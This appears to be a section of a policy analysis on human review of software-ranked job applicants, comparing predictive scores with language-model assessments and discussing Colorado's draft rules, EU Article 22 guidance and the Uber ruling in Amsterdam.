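| The reviewer's question | Predictive score | Language model's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Were the facts right? | The inputs, to compare with her application | The full text, to compare claim by claim with her application |
| Was anything missing? | A list of what the score does not take into account | Her whole application, ideally before the assessment |
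| Why did she rank 230th? | The main factors, their weights and any cutoff | The instructions and job criteria that the model received |
| Can the ranking be trusted? | Evidence that the score predicts performance in this job, with results by group | Repeated runs, and runs with one detail changed, such as her name |

If ten runs of the language model rank an applicant anywhere from 15th to 230th, the employer can't justify rejecting her because of one run. A predictive score is usually the same every time, but it can be consistently wrong for people like her. A reviewer can't discover this from her file alone and needs the validation results.

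### What counts as meaningful review

There is a strong argument for basing review requirements on how a system is used. A rejected job applicant loses the same job whichever software ranked her, and an employer shouldn't be able to avoid a review by replacing a scoring model with a chatbot. Lawmakers also don't have to rewrite the rules for each new technology. For anyone who believes that dignity requires a human to make some decisions, the type of software is irrelevant. The argument is weaker if the review is meant to catch errors, because a reviewer's chance of catching them depends heavily on the system and the information available.

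The main objection to such rules is that reviewers can satisfy them by signing off without catching errors. In Biro and colleagues' experiment, the physicians who missed two thirds of the faulty draft replies to patients had medical training, access to the patient's message and full power to change the draft. They would have met most of the legal tests in this section, which supports Green's criticism of oversight policies.

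Colorado's August draft would have required more than a signature. It called for a record of who reviewed the case, their training and authority, the times of the review, the evidence available and a written justification. Duane Morris (2026), a law firm advising employers, points out that the reasons given to the applicant also had to be specific to the evidence and could not just repeat the software's general logic. Such records would reveal if a reviewer spent two seconds on each case, but not how many wrongful rejections a slower reviewer missed.

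The August draft also treated a full reversal of the original decision as a sign that review was meaningful. This could reward bad reviewers, because someone who reverses more decisions can look more independent while catching far fewer wrongful ones. Suppose two reviewers each examine 1,000 rejections, 50 of them wrongful. One reverses 40 decisions, including 30 of the wrongful ones. The other reverses 150 but finds only 10 of the wrongful ones, hardly better than picking at random.

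Colorado's notice of rulemaking proposed two ways for a company to rebut the presumption that software had influenced a decision. The company could show that the decision-maker had recorded a judgement before seeing the output, had never seen the output, or had disagreed with it. Alternatively, it could show that a qualified person with authority had independently analysed substantial other information that supported the outcome. A judgement recorded in advance is much better evidence, because the output can't have anchored it.

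The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* argued that a match between an output and a decision does not prove that the output caused the decision. That is fair, since a manager and a program may each reject an unqualified applicant for good reasons. But the Chamber wanted regulators to consider signs such as the manager's authority to review information and reject a recommendation, which show only what the manager could have done.

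In Europe, too, a reviewer needs more than formal authority over the decision. European authorities' 2018 guidelines say that a company can't avoid Article 22 by inventing human involvement, and that routinely applying automated results without influencing them doesn't count as involvement. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after software flagged possible fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber hadn't shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

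None of the six laws requires an organisation to measure its reviewers' detection rate or false override rate. The AI Act comes closest, since it requires developers to test a high-risk system's accuracy and design it to account for automation bias. But an employer could comply without learning how often its managers catch a wrong ranking. Colorado's act doesn't even require a company to test the software. An employer wanting stronger proof could test its reviewers with planted errors and keep the results with its other records.
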